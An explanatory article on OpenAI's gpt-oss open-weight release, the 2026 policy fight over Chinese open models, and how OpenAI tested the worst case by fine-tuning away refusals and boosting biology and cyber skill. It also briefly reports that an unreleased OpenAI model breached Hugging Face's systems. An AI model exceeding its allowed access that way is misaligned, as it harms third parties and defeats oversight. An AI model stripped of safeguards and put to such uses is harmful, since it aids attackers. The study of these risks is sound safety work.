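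None of these models is a successor to gpt-oss, and OpenAI does not appear to have released any other general-purpose open-weight model by December 2026. In August, its help page still presented gpt-oss as its open-weight family. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* announcements from 21 October to 10 November include a cybersecurity model, an image model and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no open weights. SiliconANGLE noted in 2026 that OpenAI's most powerful models were still entirely closed.

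There was plenty of demand for the gpt-oss models. Hugging Face's download counts in April 2026 stood at 7.35 million for gpt-oss-20b and 4.34 million for gpt-oss-120b. Since releasing them, OpenAI has advanced its closed models from o3 to GPT-6 and beyond. Letting its open models fall behind is risky by OpenAI's own argument about soft power, because a developer who wants the strongest open model now has to choose a Chinese one.

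### The dispute over Kimi K3

That risk became a political issue in July 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. *Kimi K3*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, judged that distillation had contributed little, if anything.

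The New York Times reported that senior US officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, drew on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

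OpenAI's own statements were milder. "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness," a spokesperson told Axios, adding that these advances showed the need for a national framework that would let the United States evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. OpenAI had not explained how this framework would treat open models. It had also warned against distillation. When journalists asked Brockman about a ban on 23 July, he said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, took this to mean that Brockman opposed the ban, though he did not quite say so.

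OpenAI then signed an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, but Anthropic did not. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that others' modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that prohibition was still the wrong response, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use. They also called closed models "not inherently safe" and warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few providers, of which OpenAI is one. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* and noted that OpenAI joined late.

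OpenAI may have lobbied for restrictions and also meant what it signed. The signatories of the letter, which does not mention China, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules. A company could support both requests and still want the government to act against a Chinese developer it suspects of distillation. Forlini suggested another motive for OpenAI to oppose a ban. The company had recently needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may not want officials deciding which models companies can offer.

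The administration backed away from broad measures after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* also cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised open weights much more sharply than the company did. He wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He also called such models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. Interconnects explains the economics behind this claim. When strong models are free, companies with closed models cannot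 charge as much, so they have less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect less from these companies and provide less money.

Interconnects accepts this reasoning but welcomes the result, because slower progress gives society more time to adapt and cheap models spread the benefits more widely. It describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, and attributes much of the backlash to his using the word "communism" without explaining it. Ball's economic point closely resembles one Altman made to the board in 2022, when he hoped an open release would make it harder for OpenAI's rivals to raise money. Chinese releases now threatened to make it harder for OpenAI.

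### How far behind are open models, and should they need a licence?

Interconnects estimated in July 2026 that K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to three to five. It left open whether this gap was between open and closed models or between Chinese and American ones, since the best open models are Chinese. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and at the end of 2026 the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones. These comparisons cover only models the public can use. Altman said in the autumn that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model.

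He was speaking to POLITICO's *Decoded*, and Huxiu published a condensed Chinese version of the interview on 14 October as *Sam Altman专访* (2026). Altman said AI could go badly wrong in two ways: people could lose control of it, or a few companies or a single superpower could end up controlling it in the name of safety. He wanted OpenAI to steer between the two. He thought society should tolerate limited harms that it understands in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but should not risk a catastrophe even once.

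Altman therefore supported testing requirements and limits for frontier models, but opposed requiring licenses for models one or two generations behind, even if some harm followed. He described this as a major disagreement with Anthropic, and said that some people in San Francisco wanted a single lab to control the technology and distribute its benefits. TechRadar reported that he had told an interviewer that summer that many people were so worried about the risks that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

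Altman proposes to counter concentrated power by putting AI in the hands of the public, which OpenAI can do through ChatGPT without releasing any weights. But unlike people who download a model, ChatGPT users still depend on OpenAI.

Altman's licensing exemption would clearly cover gpt-oss, which is far behind the frontier. Whether it would cover K3 depends on what counts as a generation. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 between the summer and the autumn of 2026, so if each new version is a generation, a model that trails by a few months would be exempt. If a generation lasts a year or more, K3 was a frontier model when Moonshot announced it and would not be exempt.

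## How did OpenAI argue that gpt-oss was safe to release, and where does the argument stop?

OpenAI cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it has released the weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the models, acknowledged that attackers could also retrain gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests. To justify the release, OpenAI therefore had to show that gpt-oss would be safe enough even with its safeguards removed.

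### The premises

OpenAI assessed the danger using its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules for testing models and deciding what safeguards they need. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

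The case for releasing gpt-oss has three premises:

1. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is below High in all three categories as released.
2. It remains below High in biology and cybersecurity after OpenAI's own staff have retrained it to be as dangerous as they can make it.
3. The retrained version adds little to the biological capabilities that people can already get from other open models.

OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights even though it would lose control of them. The third premise is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from other models and tools already available.

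### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google and Meta, had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes a harder test called malicious fine-tuning. The imagined attacker has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

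OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it stayed about as capable as before. OpenAI then used its best in-house methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. To avoid helping attackers, it published only an outline of the procedure and kept the retrained weights private, so outsiders cannot check the scores directly.

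OpenAI chose four of the biology tests itself. One has multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down, and another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, test whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished ones from experts' own work. All scores are percentages.

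| | Specialist know-how | Long answers on threats | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, retrained | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
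| Human experts | 63 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

(The expert figures are 80th-percentile scores, except for the long answers, where OpenAI had only a rough estimate. The original gpt-oss scored zero there because it refused to answer.)

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss roughly equalled o3 on the tests of long answers and specialist know-how, and fell well short of it on the two about laboratory procedures. (Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss was one point ahead on know-how, but o3 is ahead in both their scores and the model card.) Among the other open models, Kimi K2 came close to gpt-oss on know-how, and DeepSeek and Qwen did better on the long answers. gpt-oss was the best open model on laboratory procedures, by about four points on ProtocolQA and seven on TroubleshootingBench.

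The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run four further tests, and the results were less favourable to OpenAI's case. On the three tests that have a score for o3, the retrained gpt-oss averaged 50.1 and o3 averaged 50.4. Wallace and colleagues therefore describe the two models as similar on SecureBio's tests, although they write in their abstract that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3.

The cybersecurity results were clearer. One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. Most of the failures occurred because the model managed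 its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that oversees the framework, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the method. They read a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training, saw results from o4-mini after similar retraining, and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. It strengthened the retraining where gpt-oss was weakest, added TroubleshootingBench, replaced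 an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from wrong answers.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for disclosing which recommendations it had rejected, but complained that it had promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, not kept the promise, and then quietly removed it.

The reviewers did not endorse the release. METR (2025) wrote that OpenAI had limited METR's suggestions to those the company could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR had not assessed whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

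METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and only part of the sixth, which was to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, likely attacks and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below human experts on particular tests, but not that it was below the High threshold, which is the claim in the first two premises.

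### Is o3 a sound yardstick?

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 is well below the High threshold. METR described o3 as close to that threshold and said the model had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. On the fourth, ProtocolQA, o3 scored 39.2%, not far below the median expert's 42%.

One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to leave ProtocolQA out of its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA provided "a unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test also preserved the main evidence that o3 was below High. o3 also falls short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench, which gives some independent support for that conclusion.

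The retrained gpt-oss has a wider safety margin than o3 on the skill that matters most here, because it scored 14 points below the median expert on ProtocolQA. The second premise was therefore probably true in August 2025, though SecureBio's results make it less certain than gpt-oss's ranking below o3 suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a roughly 25% chance that people would judge in hindsight that gpt-oss-120b had been High. He still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

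Equal scores for gpt-oss and o3 also do not mean equal risk, because OpenAI could withdraw o3 but not gpt-oss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, called biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes" for models offered through an API, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. Wallace and colleagues partly allowed for this difference. They compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model, and gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

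### Could someone else make gpt-oss more dangerous?

OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers, knew the model thoroughly and spent heavily on the attempt. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning, which left less for an attacker to add. Some obvious ways to improve its performance further failed. Having many copies answer a biology question and taking the most common answer did not help, and other training and prompting methods raised cybersecurity scores by at most four points.

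OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that halving. Wallace and colleagues found this mildly reassuring, because it meant attackers might gain little quickly by putting the biology data back. But it also means that OpenAI's reduction provided little protection.

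These results make it unlikely that an ordinary criminal could have done much better in 2025, but they do not establish a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and more extensive retraining might add dangerous knowledge. OpenAI wrote in the model card that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better tools could raise them substantially. An attacker may also try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts would be conspicuous on a live system but might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws.

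METR pointed out that OpenAI's assumptions also excluded the case where a biology start-up does major retraining for its own purposes and publishes the resulting weights. An attacker could then start from a stronger model without paying for the retraining.

The larger problem is that anyone who keeps a copy of gpt-oss can later apply methods that didn't exist in August 2025. Much of the model's difficulty carrying out cyberattacks came from poor planning and clumsy tool use, so better software for guiding AI agents might improve its performance without any change to the weights. OpenAI can rerun its tests as methods improve, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded if the results are bad.

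OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be better at biology and cybersecurity, but not at AI research. For the self-improvement category, it tested only the original model and the version that no longer refused. High in this category means being as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very capable mid-career research engineer. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was not close to this level and that more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that, since its original training already included many software and research tasks. This is a reasonable basis for prioritizing the other two categories, especially as o3 and o4-mini did better on the self-improvement tests. But it is a prediction about what retraining would do, and OpenAI did not test it.

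### Does each release justify the next?

OpenAI's claim about marginal risk became easier to defend during testing because other open models improved, not because gpt-oss became less dangerous. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

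The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and gave it web access but did neither for the other three open models. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, so gpt-oss's true lead is probably smaller than the table shows. But it does have some lead, since even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench.

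Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought OpenAI had chosen "the right rule", provided that worse results would really have stopped the release. The rule sets the High threshold as an absolute limit and also forbids making matters substantially worse. But he worried about the word "substantially". One of the biology results looked to him like a potentially large jump, and gpt-oss was much smaller and cheaper to run than Kimi K2. In his view, OpenAI had released a better model because the improvement was too small to count, "and that process can then repeat".

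On ProtocolQA, the retrained gpt-oss beat the best other open model by 4.4 points, which OpenAI regarded as a small addition. If six more releases each added as much, open models would pass the expert baseline of 54% without any single developer making a large jump.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels", and said developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. This addresses the danger from OpenAI's own releases as long as the company keeps its threshold fixed, but it does not restrain a developer with no threshold. Mowshowitz conceded that if other companies will release strong models regardless, matching them does little extra harm.

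His main objection was that OpenAI's argument left out what other developers could gain from the model. gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full, so they can easily distil it and may learn how OpenAI trained it. He called the release "a huge mistake" because he expected Chinese companies to benefit most. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over the following year, but that alone does not show that gpt-oss contributed. OpenAI's tests could not have measured this effect because they examined what an attacker could do with gpt-oss.

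### GPT-6 Astra and the limit of the argument

Wallace and colleagues predicted that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, a closed model, had become its first model to reach the higher Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A year earlier, every model in the gpt-oss study had failed to complete an attack on a simulated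 network unaided.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026). The framework permitted this because the company judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra's use, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and stops the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

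Nearly all of these safeguards require OpenAI to run the model on its own servers. Refusals are part of the model, but the gpt-oss study showed that retraining can remove them almost completely. Someone with Astra's weights could therefore use its full capabilities without the protections that OpenAI based its release decision on.

The argument for releasing gpt-oss doesn't support releasing the weights of a High or Critical model, because it starts from a model below the High threshold. A different argument might justify such a release. But the framework requires OpenAI to minimise the risks of a High or Critical model before deploying it, and the company has not shown how it could do that once it has given the weights away.

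The same difficulty arises well below Astra's level. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025, as High in biology. It has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. An open model that matched any of these in the relevant field would fail the test that gpt-oss passed.

OpenAI could still move the limit. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not increase. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. If such an exception applied to open weights, a competitor's release could weaken the absolute limit that is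 supposed to stop the process Mowshowitz described. The limit may also change for other reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models, not Astra, breached Hugging Face's systems (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Building safeguards that survive retraining would be a safer way to extend the argument. Wallace and colleagues suggested research on models that users cannot easily tune for harmful tasks, along with stronger defences in society against biological and cyber threats. Such safeguards are still immature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.
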